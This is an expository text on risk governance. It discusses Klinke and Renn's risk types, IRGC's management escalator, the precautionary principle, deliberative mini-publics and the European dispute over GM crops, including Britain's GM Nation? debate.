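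Experts agree with one another about both Cassandra and Medusa risks. With a Cassandra risk, they know what is coming, but too few people act on it. Klinke and Renn partly blame short election periods, which give governments little reason to prevent damage that is decades away. With a Medusa risk, experts think the danger is small, but many other people think it is large.

When experts do disagree, the risk usually falls under another type. It is a Cyclops risk if they disagree only about the probability, as with the dam, and a Pythia or Pandora risk if they also disagree about the damage. Klinke and Renn write that scientific assessments of Pythia risks are "either highly contested or genuinely absent", and that precaution must therefore come first.

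Regulators may need to respond differently when experts disagree about a risk than when nobody has assessed it. If nobody has studied a new transgenic plant, a regulator can limit where farmers grow it until someone does. If two teams have studied it thoroughly and still disagree, another study may not help. A regulator that limits planting in that case is acting on the more pessimistic team's view, as the maxmin rule would require. This is defensible if a mistake could do irreversible harm, but the regulator should acknowledge that it chose between the teams.

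Precaution fits less well when experts have the same data but disagree about what they mean. Of the two neurologists who looked at the same brain scans, one would record some damage and the other none. An analyst who recorded the damage as "uncertain" would classify the radiation as a Pythia risk, even though both neurologists were sure of their answers.

Renn himself gave that example of electromagnetic radiation. Yet electromagnetic fields are also an example of Medusa, a type in which experts are supposed to agree that there is little harm. Klinke and Renn's 2006 article has the same problem. They class most scientific disputes about risk as ambiguity, then match ambiguity to two types in which experts mostly agree.

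Klinke and Renn propose a procedure for handling expert disagreement before a risk is assigned a type. If nobody disputes the data, they think the classification can be almost automatic. If experts disagree, Klinke and Renn suggest a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, or a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and then revise their own. These methods are meant to remove superficial disagreements. If the dispute continues, they recommend that scientists set out each camp's data and arguments for a political body to evaluate. Citizens should join the discussion if the public also challenges the assessment.

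This procedure prevents one group of experts from settling the matter alone, but the political body still has to choose one of the six types. Suppose seven of ten specialists say that radiation from phone masts is harmless, and the other three say that nobody knows yet. If the body accepts the majority view, public opposition makes this a Medusa risk, and the authorities should try to build confidence. If it treats the split as uncertainty, this is a Pythia risk, and they should take precautions. Either way, it has decided which scientists to believe. It cannot use any of the six types to record that the experts disagree and that it has no good way to choose between them.

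The criterion of incertitude doesn't solve this, because it combines several kinds of uncertainty in one indicator. Ten experts who all admit they don't know could receive the same score as two confident groups of five who disagree with each other. The first situation calls for research, but in the second, someone first has to find out whether the groups disagree about the evidence or about what counts as harm.

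### Whether the experts are right about Medusa

The German federal government describes Medusa as a special case in which the public thinks a danger is far greater than it really is. But the experts may be wrong, and officials have no independent knowledge of the danger, so they have to rely on the same studies whose conclusions people doubt.

Those studies may also fail to detect a small effect. Suppose 1,000 people in every million develop a certain cancer each year, and a new kind of radiation causes 10 more cases. By chance alone, the yearly count typically varies by about 30 in either direction, so a study that followed a million people for a year would probably miss the increase. In a country of 80 million, the radiation would still cause 800 cases a year. If it reached nearly everyone, researchers might not find those cases even in the national figures, because there would be no unexposed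 population for comparison. Klinke and Renn note that Medusa risks often affect many people, and that nobody can prove the harm statistically.

The council was not consistent about such cases. In the German federal government's account of the report, low doses of cancer-causing substances come under Cyclops, the class for serious dangers of unknown probability, while fear of cancer from weak radiation comes under Medusa, the class for exaggerated fears. It is hard to see why they belong in different classes. The difference matters to the people exposed, because the first response to a Cyclops risk is research and monitoring, while the first response to a Medusa risk is confidence-building.

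Wynne's complaint about experts who treat objections as facts about the objectors' minds also applies to Medusa. Klinke and Renn cite the uproar over transporting nuclear waste through Germany in "Castor" containers. They consider the danger to health low, but note that radiation had exceeded the legal limits in isolated cases and that this damaged trust. A protester who knew this could accept their estimate of the danger and still have good reason to distrust the people running the transports. To their credit, Klinke and Renn recommend giving the public more control and holding the operators to the law, as well as explaining that the risk is normal.

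In both of the types meant for discourse, the experts are right and the public worries either too little, about a Cassandra risk, or too much, about a Medusa risk. No type covers a danger that ordinary people notice first while most experts dismiss it, as when local citizens saw a pattern in the symptoms of Lyme disease.

Klinke and Renn offer a partial reply. They place Medusa risks in the normal area only "according to the best knowledge of experts", and they ask for more research. They say precaution is necessary because so many people may be exposed. If the data confirm that the risk is harmless, they say, an agency can skip measures to reduce it. They also want the people affected to take part in licensing decisions, since information alone won't convince them. An agency that followed this advice would do much less harm if it wrongly classed a risk as Medusa. But the advice assumes that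 important questions are still open, which doesn't fit a type whose probability and damage are supposed to be known.

Public fears are sometimes baseless. When a newspaper in Augsburg bought a steam-driven printing press in 1824, one of its editors announced that he would write his editorials in a nearby park and never enter the print shop again, and pedestrians avoided the street. A regulator who gave in to every such fear would ban many useful things. Klinke and Renn add that history has just as many worrying examples of people trusting too much in supposedly foolproof safety measures.

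It is therefore safest to treat Medusa as a provisional label and set a date for reviewing it. Klinke and Renn describe how a risk can pass through Medusa on its way to the normal area, for example when people don't believe that a danger has been reduced. An agency would also need to be ready to move a risk the other way, from Medusa to Cyclops or Pythia, if new studies gave some support to the public's fears.

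## Risk-based, precautionary and discourse-based measures

Klinke and Renn sorted risks into six types to match each type to a strategy. They recommend risk-based management for Damocles and Cyclops, precaution for Pythia and Pandora, and discourse for Cassandra and Medusa. The IRGC framework uses the same three strategies for complex, uncertain and ambiguous risks, respectively, and adds routine rules for simple ones.

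The appropriate measure depends on what prevents regulators from simply calculating the answer. For a simple risk, they can calculate it and write a rule. For a complex risk, they need a model that experts can build. For an uncertain risk, nobody can supply the numbers in time, so regulators limit the damage a surprise could do. For an ambiguous risk, more numbers would not end the dispute, so regulators have to bring the parties together.

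| Class | Strategy | Main instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Routine rules | Technical standards, labels, taxes and other incentives |
| Complex | Risk-based management and robust design | Quantitative safety goals, cost-effectiveness analysis, safety margins, backup systems |
| Uncertain | Precaution and resilience | Containment, monitoring, substitutes, strict liability, exposure as low as reasonably achievable, preparation for surprises |
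| Ambiguous | Discourse | Mediation and public deliberation, aimed at consensus or at least tolerance |

An agency may need to apply several rows of the table at once. WRR gives the example of Dutch flood managers, whose training prepared them for simple risks. Climate change has made their work much more uncertain, and plans to set aside land for emergency flooding are also partly ambiguous.

### Safety goals and robust design

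A quantitative safety goal sets a limit on how often a system may fail. Suppose a hospital loses mains power once a year on average, and its backup generator fails to start 1 time in 50. The hospital then loses all power about once in 50 years. The regulator wants this to happen no more than once in 500 years, and engineers compare three additions:

| Addition | Cost per year | Total loss of power | Meets the goal? |
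|---|---|---|---|
| A second generator on the same fuel tank | €10,000 | About once in 200 years | No |
| Batteries | €15,000 | Once in 1,000 years | Yes |
| A line to a separate grid | €40,000 | Once in 2,000 years | Yes |

The two generators share a tank, and contaminated fuel would stop both about 1 time in 200. The hospital would therefore lose all power more often than once in 2,500 years (50 × 50), the rate if the generators failed independently. The batteries fail more often than a generator, 1 time in 20, but for unrelated reasons, so a generator and the batteries would both fail once in 1,000 years (50 × 20). Under cost-effectiveness analysis, the best option is the cheapest one that meets the goal, so the hospital should buy the batteries. This method suits risks where people agree on what they want, because the goal is set beforehand.

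The batteries are also an example of robust design. IRGC calls a measure robust if it withstands threatening events, including ones that nobody fully understood or anticipated. Resilience is the ability to maintain or restore basic functions after such an event. In the hospital, that could mean keeping paper copies of the drug charts and having nurses who can ventilate patients by hand. The two overlap, but IRGC recommends robustness for complex risks and resilience for uncertain ones. This makes sense because engineers need some idea of a threat to strengthen a building against it, while nurses can ventilate patients by hand whatever caused the power failure.

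### Precaution without probabilities

IRGC advises regulators to consider precaution when the consequences of an activity could be very serious and are highly uncertain. The aim is to keep critical decisions reversible. Since regulators have no probabilities in these cases, they can't rank dangers by expected damage. Renn's white paper therefore suggests using instead some of the criteria behind the six risk types, such as persistence, ubiquity and irreversibility.

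Scientists can often measure such properties before anyone knows whether a substance makes people ill. If factories release a chemical at a steady rate, the amount in the environment eventually levels off at

stock = annual release × half-life ÷ 0.69

where the half-life is the time in years that half of the chemical takes to break down. At 100 tonnes a year, a chemical with a half-life of ten years builds up to about 1,440 tonnes, while one with a half-life of a month levels off at about 12. If the first proves toxic and the factories close, half of the stock will still be there ten years later.

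A substance's persistence shows how long any harm from it would last, but not whether it is harmful, since even sand lasts practically forever. The inertness that made halogenated hydrocarbons seem safe also let them survive long enough to reach the ozone layer. A regulator who treated persistence as a warning sign would have had reason to worry about these chemicals before anyone suspected a threat to the ozone layer.

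Too much protection also has a cost, because people lose the benefits of whatever the regulator restricts. IRGC, citing its own earlier advice on synthetic biology, says that regulators should not simply prohibit or restrict every development that involves uncertainty. Suppose a new pipe coating would bring benefits of €10 million a year, and trials would show in three years whether it is harmful. Waiting for the results costs €30 million. If the regulator permits the coating now and it turns out to be harmful, the damage depends on how long it lasts:

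- A coating that breaks down quickly does €20 million of damage before she withdraws it. Waiting costs more than that, so she should permit it now, whatever the probability of harm.
- A coating that stays in the groundwater does €200 million of damage even if she withdraws it after three years. Waiting is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 15 per cent (30 ÷ 200).

The regulator can therefore decide on one coating based on persistence, without estimating probability. For the other, the regulator still has to judge whether 15 per cent is plausible, and people who value clean groundwater differently will set different thresholds.

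### The precautionary instruments

Containment limits how far a mistake can spread. A regulator can allow a new crop only on isolated plots, under a licence that expires unless it is renewed. These limits work only for things that stay where people put them. A gene drive could spread from a small release, so scientists would have to contain it in a laboratory or cage before any release.

Monitoring shows whether the regulator can safely widen the limits, provided the damage appears soon enough. If a disease takes 20 years to develop, five years without cases provide very little reassurance.

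A substitute gives people the same benefit from a less worrying source, but regulators have to assess it as carefully as the original, which they failed to do with MTBE.

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. This gives companies, which usually know more about their products than regulators do, a reason to look for problems before selling them. But a company with assets of €50 million can't pay for €200 million of damage, and an insurer may refuse to cover a danger it can't price. WRR suggests finding other ways to cover such claims. It also proposes permits for suspect technologies, requiring holders to investigate the uncertainties.

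The rule of keeping exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, comes from radiation protection. A regulator lowers exposure until the next reduction would cost more than is reasonable. For example, factory workers might breathe in a new, untested dust. A ventilation hood costs €5,000 and removes 90 per cent of it, and a sealed room costs €500,000 and removes nearly all the rest. The hood is an easy choice even though the dust may be harmless. Whether the sealed room is reasonable depends on how harmful the dust is, which nobody knows. ALARA therefore works best while cheap reductions are available.

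### How measures should change over time

Klinke and Renn intend the measures to move a risk from the intermediate area to the normal one, where routine rules are enough. The regulator should relax precautions as knowledge grows. For example, if the isolated plots cause no problems and research reduces the uncertainty, the regulator can allow larger fields and longer licences.

More knowledge can also lead to stricter rules. WRR describes asbestos as an uncertain risk that became complex and is now simple enough for clear-cut policies. Many countries ban it because research confirmed the danger. Governments first treated nuclear energy, by contrast, as a simple or complex risk, but it became uncertain and ambiguous once people started to consider long-term waste storage and the spread of nuclear weapons.

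Regulators can relax precautionary measures only if someone does the research. Critics cited by WRR fear that nobody will, because a suspicion is already enough to justify restrictions. The European Commission's guidance from 2000 addresses this by requiring that precautionary measures be subject to review as new data arrive and be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. Critics also object that this reverses the burden of proof. WRR replies that it only redistributes the burden, often towards companies, which have the best access to the data. That is reasonable for a company with a product to sell, though a small firm may not be able to afford the studies.

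### Sunstein's objection

The precautionary principle has had fierce opponents. A representative of the Bush administration compared it to a unicorn, as WRR reports. A more serious objection, which WRR attributes to the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein among others, is that inaction also carries risks, so the principle can forbid every option:

1. Suppose the principle rules out any choice that might do serious harm, unless someone has shown that it is safe.
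2. Opponents of genetically modified crops say that growing them could do irreversible damage to the environment, so the principle rules out approval.
3. Supporters say that it will be impossible to feed large parts of the world without them, so the principle also rules out a ban.
4. The regulator has to choose one or the other, and the principle has ruled out both.

Sunstein adds that the principle may even forbid its own use, since precautions can be dangerous too. This objection succeeds against the principle as stated in the first step. In practice, a regulator who follows that version will look at only one of the dangers, probably the one people are already talking about.

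Few official texts go that far. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This removes one excuse for delay without requiring a ban, so it can't rule out every option. But the "serious or irreversible" condition doesn't always help a regulator choose, because famine is serious and irreversible too. The declaration partly avoids this conflict by covering only measures to protect the environment, a limit that someone worried about hunger may well find arbitrary.

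The European Commission's conditions go further. Regulators should start with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, and it must have identified a potential danger. Any measures should be proportionate and consistent with similar ones, and regulators should examine the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. They may sometimes decide to do nothing. WRR considers the charge of incoherence invalid once such considerations count alongside precaution. This is right, although the decision then depends mostly on weighing costs and benefits. WRR concedes that the precautionary principle becomes watered down, and that courts may end up deciding what it requires.

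Klinke and Renn demand consistent prioritisation, in which an agency ranks risks by the same criteria, whoever raises them. In the crop dispute, it would have to assess the extent, persistence and reversibility of both hunger and damage to wild plants. This corrects the one-sidedness that Sunstein criticises, but if both dangers score equally badly, the agency can't use the ranking to choose between them.

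WRR argues that both critics and defenders interpret precaution too narrowly, as an extreme form of prevention. It wants the principle to guide the whole process, starting with an active search for uncertainties. Sunstein's objection has little force against this version, since an agency can investigate the dangers of a crop and of banning it at the same time. The agency still has to decide what to do about the uncertainties it finds.

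### While the discussion is running

Ambiguous risks call for discourse, which according to IRGC should create tolerance and mutual understanding of conflicting views, and eventually reconcile them. Tolerance is quite different from consensus. In Sweden, for example, residents protested against mobile phone aerials, although experts almost unanimously saw no serious danger to health. Consensus would mean that residents and phone companies agreed on where to put an aerial, while under tolerance some residents would still object but accept the decision.

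With either result, the company still doesn't know whether it may switch the aerial on in the meantime. All the other strategies lead to measures that limit a danger, but discourse is a way of reaching a decision, and the scheme doesn't specify which measures apply until that decision is made. WRR finds it unclear whether the discourse should also cover the choice of measures or only the assessment of the risk. It cites a suggestion by Dreyer and colleagues that concern assessment could deal with ambiguity during the appraisal. The measures that follow could then be precautionary or more conventional, depending on the outcome.

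The gap matters because the interim rule usually favours one side, which then has no reason to hurry. That side is the company if the aerial stays on and the residents if it stays off. IRGC counts delays that make matters worse as governance failures, but doesn't say what should happen in the meantime. In IRGC's main example of ambiguity, genetically modified crops in Europe, the European Commission initially ruled that a precautionary approach was necessary. Precaution therefore served as the interim rule, although the scheme reserves it for uncertain risks.

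A regulator could apply the test of reversibility here too, by choosing the interim measure that is easiest to undo. For the sea wall that farmers want to strengthen and conservationists want to leave alone, she could order a temporary repair. The farmers would keep their land until the discussion ended, and the conservationists would wait a few years for their marsh. The test doesn't help when every interim rule is final for someone. During the Dutch abortion debate, even a temporary ban would have been final for a woman who was already pregnant, and opponents would have considered each abortion under a temporary permission just as irreversible.

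## Who takes part at each level of the escalator

While an interim rule is in force, the authority needs a way to decide whom to invite to the discussion. IRGC's framework uses a rule called the risk management escalator. As risks go from simple to complex to uncertain to ambiguous, more people take part and they discuss a wider range of questions.

| Class | Who joins | New type of conflict | Discourse | Question |
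|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Agency staff | None | Internal | What is the cheapest way to meet the standard? |
| Complex | Outside experts | Cognitive: what is true? | Epistemological | How does the hazard cause harm, and how much? |
| Uncertain | Affected stakeholders | Evaluative: how do the risks and benefits compare? | Reflective | How much precaution is enough? |
| Ambiguous | The wider public | Normative: which values should count? | Participatory | Does society want this at all? |

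Each level includes the people and conflicts of the levels below it. In some papers, Renn and his colleagues call the internal discourse "instrumental" and the epistemological discourse "epistemic" or "cognitive".

In its 2017 diagram of the escalator, IRGC puts industry experts on the lowest level, alongside regulators. The maker of a chemical can therefore take part from the start, while people who live near the factory join only at the third level. The company knows its product best, but it also has an interest in keeping the risk classified as simple.

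### Agency staff and outside experts

For a simple risk, agency staff apply existing rules and check that people comply. They may ask companies how to meet a standard more cheaply, but they don't need a public debate.

For a complex risk, the agency needs outside experts, who may disagree. At a hearing, each expert testifies and answers questions. Hearings are inexpensive and show the range of expert opinion, but they rarely resolve their disagreements. A standing committee has more time, though its members often agree only if they had similar views to begin with.

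A group Delphi is designed to find out why experts disagree. Suppose twelve toxicologists have to estimate how many people a solvent makes ill each year:

1. The organisers divide them at random into four groups of three, and each group agrees on a figure. The results are 20, 25, 30 and 90.
2. The group furthest from the others has to defend its figure to everyone. It turns out that this group counted children living near the factories, while the others counted only workers.
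3. The organisers mix the groups and repeat the exercise. Now that everyone includes the children, the figures fall between 80 and 100.
4. They stop when another round no longer changes the results.

Averaging the first four figures, which gives about 41, would have hidden the reason for the gap. But the method can't supply knowledge that nobody in the room has. If all twelve had forgotten the children, they would have wrongly agreed on about 25.

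### Stakeholders and the margin of safety

When a risk is uncertain, experts first explain what they don't know. The people who might suffer harm and the people who would benefit then discuss how large a margin of safety they want. Those who might suffer harm have to say how much uncertainty they will accept, and those who would benefit have to say how much they will pay to reduce it.

They can do this at a round table, through a mediator or by negotiated rule-making, in which an agency and the affected groups draft a regulation together. The US Congress endorsed negotiated rule-making in a 1990 act and reauthorised it permanently in 1996 (Coglianese, 1997, *Assessing Consensus*). All these methods favour people who belong to an organisation. A trade union can send a delegate, but an unorganised group of tenants may not hear about the meeting.

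Public authorities often hold stakeholder hearings instead, because the law requires them. Renn advises against hearings, which tend to harden positions, except to learn what organised groups object to.

### Citizens' juries and consensus conferences

A dispute over an ambiguous risk may be about something other than risk. In the debate over "designer babies", some people object to the goal of improving children's genes, however safe the procedure. Renn therefore wants the discussion to begin with the question of what the issue is, and to include people whom the decision affects only indirectly.

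One method is the citizens' jury, or planning cell. The organisers choose people at random, put them in panels of 20 to 25 and give every panel the same programme of lectures, hearings and site visits over three to five days. Several hundred people can take part in parallel panels. If most panels separately reach similar conclusions, the organisers treat those conclusions as the view an informed public would hold.

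Low participation weakens that inference. Only 5 to 10 per cent of the people selected take part, so the organisers would have to invite 2,000 to 4,000 people to fill eight panels of 25. Those who accept probably have more free time, or care more about the subject, than those who don't.

The Danish Board of Technology developed another method, the consensus conference, in which a small group of volunteers studies an issue, questions experts and politicians in public, and writes recommendations. These conferences have worked best in small countries with a habit of consensus, such as Denmark, Norway and Switzerland. In Britain, France and Germany, politicians gave them little time and officials often endorsed the results without acting on them. Researchers call citizens' juries, consensus conferences and similar forums "mini-publics".

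### Keeping knowledge and values apart

Under the escalator's rules, participatory discourse should not try to settle questions of knowledge, and expert panels should not try to settle conflicts of values. For example, a panel of chemists can find out whether an incinerator's filters catch dioxin, which a citizens' jury can't discover by discussion, but the chemists have no special authority to say whether a poor district should take the whole region's waste.

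The rule allows laypeople, including plant operators and local residents, to join an epistemological discourse if they know relevant facts, such as which way the smoke drifts on winter mornings. At that stage, they may discuss only what happens, not whether it is tolerable.

Most real disputes involve both kinds of question, so Renn's cooperative discourse model gives each part to a different group:

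1. **Stakeholders supply the criteria.** Each group draws a value tree, with general values such as fairness at the top and measurable criteria, such as lorries per district, at the bottom. The organisers merge the trees. A group can give zero weight to any criterion it considers irrelevant, so nobody has to remove another group's concerns.
2. **Experts estimate the effects.** In a group Delphi, they judge how each option would perform on each criterion.
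3. **Randomly chosen citizens weigh the results.** They question the stakeholders and experts as witnesses, then recommend an option to the authority that has to decide.

In the waste dispute, residents might add the number of lorries to the tree and the operator might add cost. Engineers would then estimate lorry numbers and cost for an incinerator and a landfill, and citizens would judge how much extra money a fairer distribution of lorries is worth. This leaves technical estimates, such as emissions, to the engineers and questions of fairness to the citizens.

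*Inclusive Risk Governance* (Renn and Schweizer, 2008) describes the model as a hybrid that draws on more than two theories of participation. The model still depends on a good list of options. A citizen who thinks the region should produce less waste can recommend this only if it is already on the list or the organisers let the panel add it.

### Changed minds and settled conflicts

A deliberation can change its participants' opinions without settling the conflict among the wider public. Two well-documented cases show the difference, although both concern constitutional questions rather than risk regulation.

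In 2004 the government of British Columbia drew 160 citizens by lot for an assembly to review the province's voting system. They spent most of the year studying, holding public hearings and deliberating, then voted 146 to 7 for a form of proportional representation. The government put their proposal to a referendum in 2005 and required 60 per cent support. The proposal received 57.7 per cent, so the system stayed as it was. In a second referendum four years later, only 39 per cent voted for the change. The assembly's members had almost reached a consensus, but most voters had not studied the question as they had.

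Ireland's Citizens' Assembly took up a more bitter conflict of values. From November 2016 to April 2017, its 99 citizens spent five weekends on the constitutional ban on abortion. Of those who voted, 64 per cent chose to make abortion lawful for any reason, though most of them wanted a time limit. A parliamentary committee then considered the recommendations, and in a referendum in May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters chose to repeal the ban.

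This deliberation probably helped to change the law, since it gave politicians a detailed proposal on a subject they had long avoided. Its effect on public opinion is harder to judge, because Irish views on abortion had been shifting for years. It didn't produce agreement. The matter had to be decided by a vote, and about a third of the assembly and a third of the voters were still on the losing side.

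Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, found that researchers judge the effect of mini-publics on policy in three ways: whether decisions match the recommendations, whether policymakers consider them, and whether the political system itself changes. The Irish assembly does well by the first standard. The Canadian one fails it but does well by the second, since the government held a referendum on its proposal. Jacquet and Van der Does think it is difficult to draw general lessons from studies that use different standards.

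The evidence that mini-publics change opinions is stronger for participants than for everyone else. Surveys taken before and just after mini-publics tend to show changes in participants' opinions. In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, van der Does and Jacquet reviewed 60 studies published between 1999 and 2018 to find out whether such effects last or spread. They concluded that the evidence for most of these wider effects was still tentative.

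Mehr Demokratie's *Impacts of citizens' assemblies* is much more optimistic. This German group, which campaigns for more citizen participation, claims there is consistent evidence that people who merely learn about an assembly come to trust the government and their fellow citizens more. The systematic review deserves more weight because its authors had no cause to promote and looked for all the eligible studies. But it covers only research published before 2019, and newer work may have strengthened the case.

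*The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics* (2025), a more recent review, covers 121 articles on forums about climate change and energy. It still finds gaps in the research, including on how these forums affect justice, accountability and thinking. It recommends strong political commitment to such forums, which is consistent with the mixed record of consensus conferences.

The design of a forum also affects how well participants reason, though better reasoning doesn't guarantee agreement. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025), a comparison of 22 mini-publics, found that group-building activities at the start, combined with other favourable conditions, improved participants' reasoning.

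### Coglianese's case against consensus

The American legal scholar Cary Coglianese objects to making agreement the goal at all. Coglianese (2001), in *Is Consensus an Appropriate Basis for Regulatory Policy?*, argues that seeking consensus turns officials from accountable decision-makers into facilitators or negotiating partners. He lists six "pathologies" that it creates or makes worse. An invented negotiation between farmers, pesticide companies and residents about spraying near houses can illustrate them:

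1. **Tractability over importance.** The parties spend their time on warning signs, where they can agree, and avoid the question of which chemicals farmers may use.
2. **Imprecision.** They require farmers to keep "a reasonable distance" from houses, because not everyone would sign a rule that said 50 metres.
3. **Lowest common denominator.** The rule ends up no stricter than the most reluctant party will accept.
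4. **More time and resources.** The talks last a year. The companies can pay lawyers to attend, but the residents have to take time off work.
5. **Unrealistic expectations.** The residents believe that an agreement will end the conflict, and feel cheated when it doesn't.
6. **New sources of conflict.** People argue about who got a seat at the table, and later about whether the final rule matches the agreement.

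Coglianese concludes that a general shift to consensus would be "neither necessary nor wise", though he doesn't want officials to stop listening to the public. In a debate published as *Collaborative Environmental Law*, he says the issue is the purpose of public engagement, and that officials who pursue agreement above all else signal that they are willing to give in to interested parties.

Renn and Schweizer reply that it is a "major misunderstanding" to equate deliberation with seeking consensus. They distinguish four possible results:

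- In a **true consensus**, everyone prefers a new option to the one they originally wanted. This is rare.
- In a **tolerated consensus**, some people lose but accept that the decision serves the common good, so they do not block it. Renn and Schweizer say this has often happened in their own work on where to put unpopular facilities.
- In a **compromise**, each side gives up part of what it wanted, and everyone settles for a second or third choice.
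- In a **consensus about dissent**, the parties still disagree but understand why.

Giving up on consensus answers Coglianese's objection where a citizens' jury only reports its members' views. It is a weaker defence of negotiated rule-making, which Renn recommends for uncertain risks, because that process aims at agreement. It also does not remove the cost of a long process or the arguments over who takes part.

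Still, agreements can be specific and strong. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set a detailed schedule for phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and IRGC credits its success to the involvement of industry, scientists and governments. By 2005 the amount of ozone-depleting gases in the stratosphere had fallen 8 to 9 per cent from its peak in the early 1990s. But almost no one wanted the ozone layer to thin, so the parties negotiated mostly about means and costs.

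Normative conflicts are harder to resolve, and there is good reason to doubt that deliberation can do it. Someone who believes that abortion kills a person with a right to life won't change her mind just because she has heard a fair account of the other side. A tolerated consensus is also unlikely, because it requires the losers to recognise that the outcome is morally better, and she denies that it is.

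Renn and Schweizer give two replies. The first is that deliberation can sometimes reveal shared moral values from which the parties can develop a new option. The second is that, where it can't, it can still produce several well-argued positions and leave the choice to a parliament, an agency or a referendum. The second reply is more convincing, but in making it they concede much of the doubt. In the hardest disputes, discourse prepares a decision that some people will still oppose, as in Ireland.

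### Inviting the public last

The escalator also seems to bring in the public too late. In IRGC's diagram, civil society appears only at the top level. By the time an agency reaches that level, experts may already have decided what the problem is. Citizens can then choose between two sites for an incinerator, for example, but can't easily ask why the region needs one.

IRGC describes a similar mistake by energy companies in Germany. The companies planned pilot tests of hydraulic fracturing, which releases gas from rock by injecting fluid under high pressure. When they assessed the conditions for the tests, they underestimated how important it was to involve local communities. The communities mobilised against the projects between 2014 and 2016, and the companies cancelled them.

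In the framework's defence, IRGC also wants stakeholders in pre-assessment, where the framing takes place. Renn and Schweizer go further and ask the organisers to design the framing with all the relevant groups. They admit that some of the people invited may still reject the framing and withdraw. Renn also says participatory discourse can begin in pre-assessment and continue through every later phase.

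This corrects the diagram but is hard to apply. An agency is supposed to invite the wider public because a risk is ambiguous, yet it may not know at the start that the risk is ambiguous. If it invites only organised stakeholders, it may miss objections that no organisation has taken up. A full citizens' jury for every new risk would be far too expensive, but before the experts begin, the agency could ask a few focus groups of people who belong to no organisation what they think the problem is.

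## Genetically modified crops, nanotechnology and synthetic biology

In 2003 the British government asked citizens what they thought about genetically modified (GM) crops, which had already been in dispute for years. IRGC uses GM crops as its example of an ambiguous risk, and has also assigned risk classes to nanotechnology and synthetic biology. A class that an analyst assigns after a conflict can't have guided anyone through it, so it matters when each classification was made.

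| Technology | IRGC's class | Date of IRGC's work | State of the technology by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops | Ambiguous | 2008 and 2017 | Farmers had grown them since the 1990s, and Europe had stopped and restarted approvals |
| Passive nanomaterials | Complex | 2006 | Companies sold them in coatings and sun creams, with few specific rules |
| Active nanostructures and nanosystems | Uncertain, and for large systems also ambiguous | 2006 | Few products existed |
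| Synthetic biology | Uncertain | 2010 and 2017 | Mostly laboratory work |

### Europe's halt on GM crops

After October 1998 the EU stopped approving new GM crops. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. No law imposed this halt, so people called it a de facto moratorium. It ended in May 2004, when the European Commission allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn after the new rules had taken effect.

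IRGC's scheme prescribes public discussion for ambiguous risks such as GM crops, but Europe mostly legislated instead. Labelling suits a dispute about values because shoppers who object to GM food can avoid it without proving that it is dangerous. It is less useful to people who object to GM crops growing in a neighbouring field.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about the EU's halt in approving GM crops. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the halt had caused "undue delay" in the EU's approval procedures. It also ruled against six member states' bans on products the EU had already approved, because the governments had not based them on a risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale.

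Under the trade rules the panel applied, a government that wants to keep out a crop on health or environmental grounds needs a scientific assessment of the crop's dangers. Such an assessment does not cover the objection of a farmer who accepts that the harm is small but thinks only the seed company benefits. The rules therefore give governments a reason to present objections based on values as safety concerns. IRGC's *Guidelines for the Appropriate Risk Governance of Synthetic Biology* (2010) recognise part of this problem, and hold that the trading system is the wrong place to harmonise social and environmental standards.

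The same guidelines cite European regulation of GM crops as an example of rules that authorities designed to reassure the public rather than to deal with genuine risks, and they describe much of the European opposition as ideological. This criticism is hard to reconcile with the label "ambiguous", which IRGC reserves for disagreements it considers legitimate.

### GM Nation?

Britain held a public debate called *GM Nation?* in the summer of 2003. The debate's official evaluators, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006), record in *On evaluating the GM Nation?* that the government promised to consider lay views alongside expert advice before deciding on commercial growing. Gaskell (2004), in *Science policy and society*, quotes the debate's stated aim of informing the government about public views, "particularly at the grass roots level".

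According to New Statesman's *New Times* (2003), a steering group of supporters, opponents and people with no fixed position oversaw the exercise, which cost £500,000. In an Open University recording, a participant in the planning says the organisers had to fight to get the budget doubled and the timetable extended. Michael Meacher, an environment minister until 2003, calls the exercise "parsimonious" in the same recording and suspects that the government didn't want too many people to join in.

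The debate had two parts. In the open part, anyone could attend a meeting, visit the website or fill in a form. Açık Radyo's *GM crops?*, which reproduces a British press report, gives 675 meetings, 20,000 attendees and 36,557 returned forms. The number of meetings is uncertain because local groups organised most of them, and the Open University puts it between 400 and 700. If 20,000 people attended, the debate cost about £25 for each of them.

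The closed part consisted of ten discussion groups. The organisers left out people who knew a lot about GM crops or had already taken part in the controversy. Each group met twice, at the beginning and end of the consultation, so the organisers could see how views changed.

More than half of those who took part in the open part said that nobody should ever introduce GM crops, according to a BBC report reproduced in GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* (2003). Among those who returned a form, 93 per cent thought that profit drove the technology.

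But people had chosen whether to take part. Suppose that in a population of 100,000, 30 per cent oppose GM crops, 10 per cent support them and the rest have no firm view. If 1 per cent of opponents, 0.5 per cent of supporters and 0.1 per cent of the others return a form, the organisers receive 300 forms from opponents, 50 from supporters and 60 from the others. Opponents then make up 73 per cent of the replies but only 30 per cent of the population.

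The real evaluators, who collected data for 12 months, also found that the debate overestimated the strength of anti-GM feeling, though they considered it innovative (FoodNavigator, *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*, 2004). A representative survey would have been a useful check. *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) discusses this use of surveys, with *GM Nation?* as its case.

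A self-selected debate can still collect the arguments people make, including ones officials had not thought of. It also shows how many people care enough to spend an evening on the subject, but not how common a view is. *GM Nation?* was supposed to report the "spectrum" of public opinion, which it could do fairly well, but politicians and newspapers read it as a vote.

The timing was also bad. The public meetings lasted about six weeks and ended in July, but the main new evidence about the crops, the results of the government's field trials, came out only in October. In the trials, fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and insects than conventional fields, while fields of GM maize had more.

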